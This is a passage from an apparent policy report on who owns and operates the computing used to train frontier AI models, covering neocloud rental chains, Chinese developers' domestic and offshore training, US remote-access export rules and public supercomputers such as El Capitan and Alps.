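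The last column covers all AI chips, not only those at large sites. Its lower figures include only CoreWeave among the strict neoclouds. The upper figures add the 17 percent of chips in Epoch AI's "everyone else" group, although neoclouds don't own all of them.

Oracle makes a large difference because it owns the chips at Abilene. For a customer check, it belongs with CoreWeave, since both mainly rent out their AI chips. SpaceX is harder to classify, because counting everything it owns treats the machines that train Grok as if they were for rent. That count gives 21 percent for June, while counting only Colossus 1, all of which Anthropic rents, gives 15 percent.

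The neocloud share also depends on whether one counts who owns the chips or who operates the site. Assigning Abilene to Crusoe, the neocloud that appears to run its buildings, would raise the strict June share from 4 to 10 percent with no change in chip ownership. Epoch AI lists Fluidstack as the owner of the chips at Lake Mariner, but finance vehicles hold title to the TPUs that Anthropic leases. If Lake Mariner's chips are among those TPUs, Fluidstack only manages them, and the strict share falls to 3 percent.

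Four of the 41 sites, including DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, have no listed chip owner. If neoclouds owned the chips at all four, the strict June share would be 9 percent.

### Chains of renting

Microsoft is the listed user at Helios and Sines, but it may not be the final user. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

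A customer check at Sines would identify a different party at each link in the supply chain. The site is named after Start Campus, which presumably supplies the building and power, and Nscale owns the chips.

| Link | Supplier | Customer | What a check would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Start Campus | Nscale | A cloud company has rented the building |
| Chips | Nscale | Microsoft | A larger cloud company has rented the chips |
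| Cloud service | Microsoft | An outside developer, or Microsoft's own teams | The developer's name, if there is one |

Only Microsoft's check could identify an AI developer. Start Campus and Nscale could each check their customer perfectly and still report only a company that regulators already know. Microsoft would find no outside customer if its own researchers were using the chips, which would be in-house training on a neocloud's machines.

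If Microsoft provided 45 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, then for nearly half of its business CoreWeave was checking another cloud company. How much of that capacity Microsoft rented to its own customers is unknown.

A government could place the duty on the last company that sells the computing, or make each provider ask about subletting, as Egan and Heim proposed. Either rule would identify the developer but might not provide a usable record of what it did. Nscale could have the record of how many chips were running and for how long, all under Microsoft's name, while Microsoft would know which developer it had given them to. The government would then have to combine the two companies' records, which it could do only if both used the same reference for each cluster. If Nscale hands over bare machines and Microsoft runs its own cloud software on them, Microsoft has both the usage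 record and the developer's identity, and the problem is much smaller.

The companies in a rental chain can also fall under different jurisdictions. Nscale, a European neocloud, is renting out chips to Microsoft in Sines, Portugal, so an ordinary US customer-check law would reach Microsoft more easily than Nscale. CoreWeave is American, but more than 1.3 of its 4.6 gigawatts under contract are abroad, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

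Some chains are getting longer. In the third quarter, about a third of Nebius's revenue ($325 million) was a one-time payment from what it calls its asset-light business, according to Zacks. Partners pay for the chips, and Nebius supplies the system design and cloud software. Nebius could be the operator if customers sign up with it, or the partner could be if it sells the capacity itself using Nebius's software. A rule would have to specify which one checks customers.

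Some of CoreWeave's chips legally belong to a subsidiary that most customers will never have heard of, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. The subsidiary can borrow up to $8.5 billion to buy and install computing equipment, and its lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns. This separate ownership matters little as long as CoreWeave operates the chips, since the operator has the records. CoreWeave also has the right to resell some capacity that customers have already committed to, so the company named in a contract isn't always the one using the chips. CoreWeave finds the new user in those cases and can check it.

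### Training or serving users

Developers could have trained frontier models at several of these sites, but no developer of the 24 models classified earlier named a strict neocloud as the host. The closest case is Mixtral, which CoreWeave helped Mistral train, but it is well below the working threshold. The evidence for neoclouds is much stronger if Oracle is included, because it hosted GPT-5.5 and Grok-2. Including SpaceX adds only in-house runs such as Grok 3.

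Developers seldom name an ordinary cluster, so their silence about the five neocloud sites is weak evidence. Opening dates are stronger evidence. Helios had no chips running in early April 2026, so it cannot have hosted GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark, both released that month. Even if it opened on schedule at the end of June, it would have been running for barely two months before the September releases. Sines had 32,000 H100e from April, enough for a run above the 10^25 threshold but small compared with the largest runs of 2026.

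Denton and Lake Mariner are more plausible hosts. Denton had about 130,000 H100e from late February. Lake Mariner had 72,000 H100e from the end of March, and Anthropic is one of its listed users. A 90-day run there starting then would have finished by the end of June with about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, in time for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it would probably have preferred its larger clusters at Amazon for pre-training. Lake Mariner would have been better suited to reinforcement learning.

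CoreWeave claims nine of the ten leading model developers as customers, but those developers may train their main models elsewhere. The investment newsletter longyield describes CoreWeave as becoming "default overflow capacity" for the frontier-model industry. Overflow work would mostly be serving users and running experiments, so neoclouds could be very important to frontier research while hosting few final training runs.

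### More sellers, but dependent ones

Whether neoclouds weaken the claim that few parties own the computing power depends on the threshold for training runs. Ten named companies own the chips at 37 of the 41 large sites, and only three of them are neoclouds in the strict sense. A rule aimed at runs of 10^26 operations or more could include these neoclouds with little added burden. At 10^25 operations, many smaller neoclouds could supply the 3,900 H100s needed, so a regulator would have to supervise dozens of sellers.

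Neoclouds support the claim that owner and developer are separate parties, but some depend heavily on the customers they would be checking. More than 90 percent of the contract value that Nebius signed in the third quarter came with prepayments, which covered more than the capital cost of the capacity involved. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, and it borrows against customer contracts. A neocloud that cut off a large customer could therefore lose both revenue and the security for its loans.

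CoreWeave could not easily absorb such a loss. In the third quarter it earned $207 million from operations and paid $846 million in net interest. Nvidia, which supplies its chips, would also lose money if a big customer left, and it owns close to 13 percent of CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026). Like Oracle and Amazon, CoreWeave would probably cut off a large customer only under a government order.

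This arrangement may change. CNA reports that Nebius lost more than a third of its market value in October 2026, when investors worried about CoreWeave's debt and whether neoclouds could keep raising money. Microsoft is building its own data centers and could stop renting. Higher rents also make owning more attractive to large developers, and Nebius's average price per GPU-hour rose by more than 20 percent in a single quarter.

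Some CoreWeave customers, however, have committed to renting into the next decade. At the end of March 2026, the company had $98.8 billion of work still to deliver under signed contracts, about a quarter of it between April 2030 and March 2033.

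## Frontier training in China

Chinese AI developers get computing power in the same ways as American ones, but they disclose less about it. This section classifies twelve leading Chinese models from 2024 to 2026. The developers probably trained five on rented machines and four on machines they owned. For the other three, public evidence doesn't settle who owned the chips. Most of this training seems to happen on Chinese-owned chips inside China, which a US customer check could not reach. A check could reach Chinese companies that rent abroad.

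### Three sources of computing at home

The largest Chinese developers, like Google, also sell cloud computing. Alibaba trains the Qwen models, Tencent trains Hunyuan, and ByteDance trains Doubao. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus was the only site in China in Epoch AI's June 2026 table, which lists Alibaba as both owner and user. The campus had about 66,000 H100e in September 2025 and 130,000 from January 2026, which is enough for a 90-day run of about 3.3 × 10^26 operations. The table doesn't show whether Alibaba trained Qwen there.

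DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, trains mainly on chips that it or High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, owns. High-Flyer bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research before the United States restricted their sale.

Smaller developers rent cloud computers. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had to describe their suppliers when they listed in Hong Kong. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which reviews both prospectuses, reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. MiniMax's prospectus identifies its cloud suppliers only by letter. Five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore, and one is incorporated in both places. Zhipu's largest suppliers in 2022 and 2023 included sellers of computing hardware, so it probably owned some machines then. By 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies, and every cloud supplier it listed was Chinese.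 This may be partly because Zhipu has been on the US government's Entity List, which restricts sales of US technology to named organisations, since January 2025.

iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* reports that MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, $58.4 million would rent about 4,400 H100s for the full nine months, slightly more than the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 operations. Alibaba also indirectly held 13.66 percent of MiniMax, with 3.64 percent of the votes, and one of its executives sat on MiniMax's board. Alibaba would lose money as both investor and supplier if it cut MiniMax off, as Amazon would with Anthropic.

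These prospectuses are the best Chinese evidence because a company is liable for false statements in them. But they omit suppliers' names and cover only companies that have chosen to sell shares.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has published no prospectus, and the evidence that it rents is indirect. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot for about $800 million, and the Financial Times reported that part of the payment was in cloud credits. Moonshot could almost certainly have used those only on Alibaba's machines. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* says the US government has also alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in data centers in East Asia, and that the company reportedly sought access through Europe too. In both accounts, Moonshot used other companies' machines.

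### Twelve models

The table uses the same columns and evidence grades as the earlier table for models from outside China. The grade is for the evidence on who the host and chip owner were, so a developer may have been quite open about the type of chip and still have a low grade.

| Model | Released | Host or site | Chip owner | Separate companies? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | Nov 2024 | Tencent clusters | Tencent | No | Inferred |
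| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek cluster | DeepSeek or High-Flyer | No | Inferred |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | Jan 2025 | ByteDance's own or leased sites | Unclear | Unclear | Inferred |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | Apr 2025 | Huawei cluster | Huawei | No | Inferred |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apr 2025 | Alibaba's own or leased sites | Unclear | Unclear | Inferred |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | Rented clusters | Unnamed cloud companies | Yes | Strong |
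| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Jul 2025 | Rented, perhaps from Alibaba | A cloud company | Probably | Inferred |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | Jul 2025 | Chinese clouds | Chinese cloud companies | Probably | Inferred |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Jan 2026 | Rented, place disputed | A cloud company | Probably | Inferred |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | Feb 2026 | Chinese clouds | Chinese cloud companies | Probably | Inferred |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | Alibaba's own or leased sites | Unclear | Unclear | Inferred |
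| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | Probably DeepSeek clusters | DeepSeek or High-Flyer | Probably not | Inferred |

The evidence is strong only for MiniMax-M1, and MiniMax said that it rents but did not name the provider. Excluding the three unclear models, five of nine were trained on rented computers. Adding all twelve to the 24 models classified earlier would put the rented share between 50 and 58 percent of 36 models, depending on how the unclear ones are counted, compared with 54 percent before.

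Most of these runs were small. Several developers have published enough to repeat the earlier calculation for Llama 2 (six operations per parameter per token), counting only the parameters active for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
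| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The first five use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, so they take far less computation than their total size suggests (about a trillion parameters for Kimi K2). The estimates leave out reinforcement learning and every experiment before the final run, but only one of the six exceeds the working threshold of 10^25 operations. A customer check that applied this threshold to single runs would have missed the other five, even if every provider in China had used it. A check on a customer's total use might have caught some of them, since research and development at MiniMax and Zhipu cost four to eight times as much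 as the final runs.

### What DeepSeek's chip counts mean

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a third of peak speed, that comes to:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations a second × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

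This is the same as the figure from tokens and parameters, so the report is at least consistent with itself.

DeepSeek then multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 to get the $5.576 million cost that many news stories repeated. The assumed price doesn't show that DeepSeek rented the chips, and DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and experiments. The company's later paper on R1, a model it built from V3 with reinforcement learning, gave a cost of $294,000 for training on 512 H800s, which covers only that added stage. In material published with the paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

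Outside estimates count something else, the company's whole stock of chips. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, shared between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. (The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 restrictions.) The last three types explain the "50,000 GPUs" in the press, which some people turned into 50,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed and an A100 about 32 percent, so the whole stock was worth:

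10,000 × 0.32 + 10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 ≈ 28,000 H100e

The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 7 percent of this. That is in line with the 10 percent of research and development spending that went to OpenAI's final runs in 2024. DeepSeek's figure of about 2,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 can therefore both be right, which resolves most of the apparent contradiction.

The sources disagree about the H100s, which the United States has barred from sale to China since 2022. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 of them. Nvidia said its review showed DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. None of the three published its evidence. Nvidia had sales to protect, the official was defending export restrictions, and DeepSeek had good reason not to list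 any restricted chips it held.

Information on where DeepSeek trains now is also poor. A late-2025 Tom's Hardware story, reposted by 3DTested, describes DeepSeek as an exception among Chinese developers because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban and still trained in China. The story places the company in Shanghai, although its headquarters are in Hangzhou, and this error casts doubt on the rest. But the claim matches DeepSeek's own papers and High-Flyer's early chip purchases. If it is right, customer checks at compute providers would miss the developer whose models have worried Washington most.

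### Huawei's chips and state-backed centers

At least one run above the working threshold took place on Chinese chips. Huawei's paper on Pangu Ultra says Huawei trained the model on 8,192 of its Ascend processors, and the published token count implies just over 10^25 operations. Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips can do this, and no outsider has repeated the run. Pangu Ultra has also never ranked among the most capable models. The run shows that large-scale training on Ascend chips is possible, but no leading Chinese developer is known to have trained a flagship language model this way.

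Other companies have made weaker claims. iFlytek, which is partly state-owned, says it trains its Spark models on a Huawei-based cluster. According to Zhipu's prospectus, as reported by ChinaTalk, iFlytek had the largest share of China's language model market in 2024, at 9.4 percent, but that figure reflects customers, not the scale of training. State-owned China Telecom announced in September 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on domestic chips. Zhipu said it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei hardware.

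By contrast, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. Chinese companies generally seem to divide the work this way. TechSpot reports that they still prefer Nvidia for training because its software is more mature, and increasingly run finished models on domestic chips.

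China's local governments and state-owned companies have also built many "intelligent computing centers" that rent capacity to companies and researchers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80 percent of the newly built computing power was unused. Many of the builders had little experience with AI, and some built clusters that were poorly suited to large training runs or too far from users to serve them well.

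Official figures are of little help in determining whether Chinese developers train frontier models on rented computers, because they combine private and public machines and measure installed capacity rather than use. China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing" at 788 × 10^18 operations a second at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to roughly 790,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is of the same order, with Chinese companies owning the equivalent of just over 1 million H100s.

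The clearest case of training at a state-backed center is from 2021, when Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, trained the 200-billion-parameter model PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips. No developer of the twelve models in the table has named a state-backed center as its host. This is only weak evidence that they trained elsewhere, because most of them named no host at all, and Chinese cloud companies may themselves rent from such centers.

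Chinese public bodies must publish many of their purchases, so procurement notices also show some of what state buyers acquire. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that traces illicit networks, searched six months of these notices and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The group also traced 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the same price per chip, those shipments would have contained about 440 more. Together, these roughly 500 chips would need almost two years to finish a training run of 10^25 operations.

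C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and that must be right, because Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggled chips is about 600 times larger than what C4ADS found. Procurement records can prove that chips reached a particular buyer, but they can't show how many reached China, and private developers such as DeepSeek don't publish tenders.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

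For several years Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them in other countries. Such rentals are the cases with the best public evidence.

| User | Location | Chips | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | The provider, as far as is known |
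| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unnamed |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia | High-end Nvidia chips, number unknown | Non-Chinese operators |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon's cloud | A100s and H100s, number unknown | Amazon |

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the INF Tech and Tencent deals, based on press reports. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and GB200. Tencent's deal was worth $1.2 billion. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, Tencent's order equals about 37,500 H100s, nearly enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. No public evidence shows whether Tencent used the chips for training.

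Tan suggests that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true for a run like GPT-6 Astra's, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, but not for the leading Chinese models. INF Tech's cluster had almost three times the computing power of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 and could have repeated that run in about three weeks. INF Tech probably didn't use it to train such a model, since it was reportedly building AI systems for finance and science.

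The Malaysian case shows that a developer can train a model abroad by moving only a few staff and its data. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, and their company rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asia Times summarises. MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* adds that each engineer carried 15 drives, 80 terabytes altogether, and that they took the trained model's parameters home. At the usual eight chips per server, the company had about 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, a 90-day run would come to about 6 × 10^24 operations, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

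The evidence for Alibaba and ByteDance comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that both were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased steadily since April, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The companies leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which carried the report, quotes a data-center operator in Singapore who called the practice "all legally compliant". An operator with Chinese tenants would be expected to say this, but most lawyers agreed at the time. The Decoder reports that ByteDance has since gained access to Blackwell chips that stay in Malaysia.

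Because of these reports, the table lists the owner of the chips behind Qwen and Doubao as unclear. If the reports are right, Alibaba and ByteDance, like Meta, own large fleets and also rent. They may also split a model's training between countries. 3DTested notes that private Chinese data can't leave China, so developers that pre-train a model abroad must still do any training on Chinese users' data there.

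Foreign operators may themselves have ties to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has owners who may have such ties, according to C4ADS. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. At $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 150,000 chips, though the hardware probably included servers and networking equipment. It is not publicly known who used the hardware.

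### Which US rules applied

No US rule clearly forbade these deals when the companies signed them. In October 2023 BIS, the export-control agency, barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether a chip that stays in Malaysia and serves a Chinese renter is "for" that renter. BIS had stated in earlier guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

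BIS changed its position in November 2026 and now says that the 2023 control covered remote access all along, at least where the Chinese company is the data center's main user, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On that reading, some operators in Southeast Asia may have been breaking US law for three years without knowing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that the agency once thought it lacked the power to control remote access.

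The new rule would cover every case above whose size is known, if the operator wanted more advanced chips. Its limit of about 760 H100s applies to the combined total for all customers based in China or other restricted countries. INF Tech's chips come to about 7 times the limit, Tencent's to 45 times, and the 300 Malaysian servers to about 3 times if they held H100s. The rule counts linked data centers as one, which makes it harder to split a project to stay under the limit. A customer's location is based on where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so MiniMax could not avoid the rule by renting through either of its Singapore subsidiaries. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

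The rule leaves two large gaps. One is an exemption for commercial recommender systems. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes these as the kind that online retailers and social media companies use, and ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest. A cluster in Johor could run TikTok's recommender system without a license and later train Doubao. The operator would need authorisation for that change, according to National Law Review, but it would first have to notice the change, and ByteDance's chip-hours might look the same before and after.

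The second gap is chips rented inside the United States. The rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in Texas, because the chip has not been exported, The National Law Review notes. Tan thinks some companies probably do this but most prefer other countries, where US agencies have less power to collect intelligence. Shenzhen University's rental from Amazon came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let US cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious use to the Commerce Department but would not require them to identify anyone, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

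Nvidia has meanwhile imposed its own check, telling buyers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Nvidia can enforce this without any new law by refusing further orders. But an operator with 280,000 H100e could still qualify while renting 140,000 of them to Chinese developers, nearly 200 times the limit in the government's rule.

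American politicians often describe how much computing power Chinese companies rent in strong terms but without figures. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The cases above support the claim that Chinese companies used the loophole, but they don't show how much of China's frontier training depended on it.

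### Sites with no named user

Some of the largest sites in Southeast Asia have no publicly known user. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, which also has no listed owner, grew from about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, and Epoch AI projected in its June table that it would reach 490,000 by October. Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, grew from 40,000 H100e in May 2025 to 84,000 by April 2026. Oracle is the listed owner, and no user is listed. By late November Epoch AI also covered a second DayOne site in Malaysia, at Kempas.

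Several facts suggest that the users are Chinese, but none identifies a tenant. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-center company. Johor's boom owes much to Chinese demand, and Tan expects much of the region's new capacity to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. However, American cloud companies are also spending heavily in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Oracle could be serving almost anyone from Batam.

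Treating these sites as unknown leaves a wide range of estimates for offshore compute. The three offshore cases with a reported size total about 46,000 H100e, less than 5 percent of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Adding all of Nusajaya and Batam, at their spring 2026 sizes, would raise the total to about 410,000 H100e, or roughly 40 percent of what they owned. Neither figure includes what Alibaba and ByteDance lease, except where they are the unnamed tenants, so the total could exceed 410,000 H100e.

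### Whose law reaches which run

| Where the training happens | Who is known or thought to do it | What a check by the US or its allies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chips in China | DeepSeek, Tencent, Huawei; Alibaba and ByteDance in part | Nothing beyond controlling the sale of US chips |
| A Chinese cloud in China | Zhipu, MiniMax, probably Moonshot | The same |
| Foreign-owned chips outside China | INF Tech, Tencent; reportedly Alibaba and ByteDance | Identify the customer, count its use, end its access |
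| A data center in the United States | Shenzhen University, perhaps | Identify the customer, if Congress or BIS requires it |

A foreign government can reach only the cases in the last two rows, and control over the third row depends on the host country as much as on Washington. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. That would show how many chips a site has but not who rents them. US law reaches a Malaysian operator mainly because the operator wants more Nvidia chips. The November rule increased this leverage by requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. It also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

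The pressure weakens as alternatives improve. According to Asia Times, Washington now allows Nvidia to sell H200s, though not Blackwells, to China, while Beijing wants data centers there to put domestic chips first. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a few thousand would be enough for any of the language-model runs estimated above. Strict customer checks abroad could push Chinese developers back to machines at home, where no foreign government can count their chip-hours. According to Tan, US intelligence agencies may also learn something about Chinese developers from their use of American clouds, and would lose that information if the clouds shut those developers out.

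When a model is trained inside China, only Chinese law can compel the compute provider to identify its customer. Chinese cloud companies already register customers under their real names, and developers must file their public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Beijing could therefore fairly easily compile a list of frontier developers and their hosts. It has not published such a list, and neither requirement is designed to measure training. A foreign government could get that information only by agreement with Beijing.

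## State-owned and publicly funded computing

If a government outside China trained a frontier model on its own machine, there would be no outside customer to check. There is no sign that this has happened. None of the 24 leading models classified earlier was trained on a public machine, and the largest public supercomputer outside China on the main international ranking has about 3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest private site. Public ownership is only a possible exception to the premise for now, and is most likely to become a real one in the Gulf, where state-linked companies are building data centers for American tenants.

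### From public to private ownership

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) compiled data on 500 systems. It found that governments and universities owned about 60 percent of the computing power in AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 15 percent by early 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent over the same period. The rest is in a mixed category for systems with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

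The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power, so adding one large system could change the shares noticeably. But governments publicize their machines more than companies do, so the true shift was probably larger than the measured one.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for xAI's Colossus 1 cost $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each. Performance also grew faster among the leading company systems, at 2.7-fold a year compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

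Governments did not train the leading models even when they had the largest machines. Until at least June 2023, the most powerful system in the data belonged to a government. In 2020 it was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with the computing power of about 3,500 H100s. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which Summit could have performed in three days at a third of its peak speed. A lack of public capacity therefore does not explain why the frontier developed elsewhere. Summit was meant for research across many scientific fields, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines.

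No newer version of this breakdown seems to exist. Epoch AI publishes nearly the same figures, but in early December 2026 its series still ended in 2025. Its data on large sites suggest that the trend has continued, since every chip owner listed for the sites running in mid-June 2026 was a company.

Pilz and colleagues think governments may increasingly struggle to follow AI progress because companies own the leading systems. They suggest requiring companies to report their largest machines and total computing power, similar to the duty on operators of large clusters discussed earlier.

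### How large the public machines are

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus 1 in March 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s. Its size relative to Colossus 2 today is:

0.22 × 200,000 = 44,000 H100e

44,000 ÷ 1,475,000 = 3.0 percent

The first step uses 16-bit speeds and the H100e figures for private sites use 8-bit speeds, but this should make little difference. The other machines in the table are even smaller. The last column uses the earlier rule of thumb for 90-day runs.

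| Public machine | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,000 | 3.0% | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 25,000 | 1.7% | 6 × 10^25 |
| Frontier, United States | 14,600 | 1.0% | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 0.7% | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,100 | 0.4% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 0.4% | 1.4 × 10^25 |

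The figure for Alps is its number of GH200s, an Nvidia chip whose GPU has about the same peak speed as an H100. JUPITER uses the same chip, so its size follows roughly from the two machines' scores on the benchmark behind TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. JUPITER scored 1,000 petaflops (10^15 operations a second), according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and Alps scored 434.9, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026):

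10,752 × 1,000 ÷ 434.9 ≈ 24,700

The benchmark measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, so it is a poor way to compare different kinds of chip. ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI opened in 2025, and newer public machines in Japan or Britain may be larger.

Each of the six machines could complete a run above the working threshold of 10^25 operations, but only if its owner gave one project the whole machine for much of three months. Public centers normally divide their time among many research projects, and El Capitan's main job is simulating nuclear weapons. Even if El Capitan did nothing else, it would need about 17 months for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's (about 6.5 × 10^26 operations by the earlier estimate). The six machines together have about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

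The public machines also seem to be growing slowly. TOP500 (2026) reports that its top ten did not change between June and November 2026 and that only 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest ever. Participation is voluntary, so the list can miss machines. Solstice, which the US Energy Department announced in October 2025 with Nvidia and Oracle, would change the comparison. Its planned 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would come to about 250,000 H100e, nearly six times El Capitan. At that size, it would almost certainly have entered the top ten if its owners had run the benchmark on it, so it probably wasn't fully running by November.

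### Apertus and other publicly trained models

The best-documented recent model from a public machine is Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, call it the first academic model of its kind at 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues' *Apertus* (2025) describes a training text of 15 trillion tokens and a run that used up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 chips. Counting six operations per parameter per token gives:

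6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24

Its energy use gives a second estimate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, gives roughly 5 gigawatt-hours for the original pre-training, assuming 560 watts per chip. That is about 8.9 million chip-hours, or 1.1 × 10^25 operations at a third of peak speed. The energy figure may also include a smaller version with 8 billion parameters. Most of the remaining difference would disappear if the chips reached a little over a fifth of their peak speed, which is plausible for a machine that engineers were still adapting to AI work. Coles and colleagues describe fixing storage bottlenecks and an unstable network.

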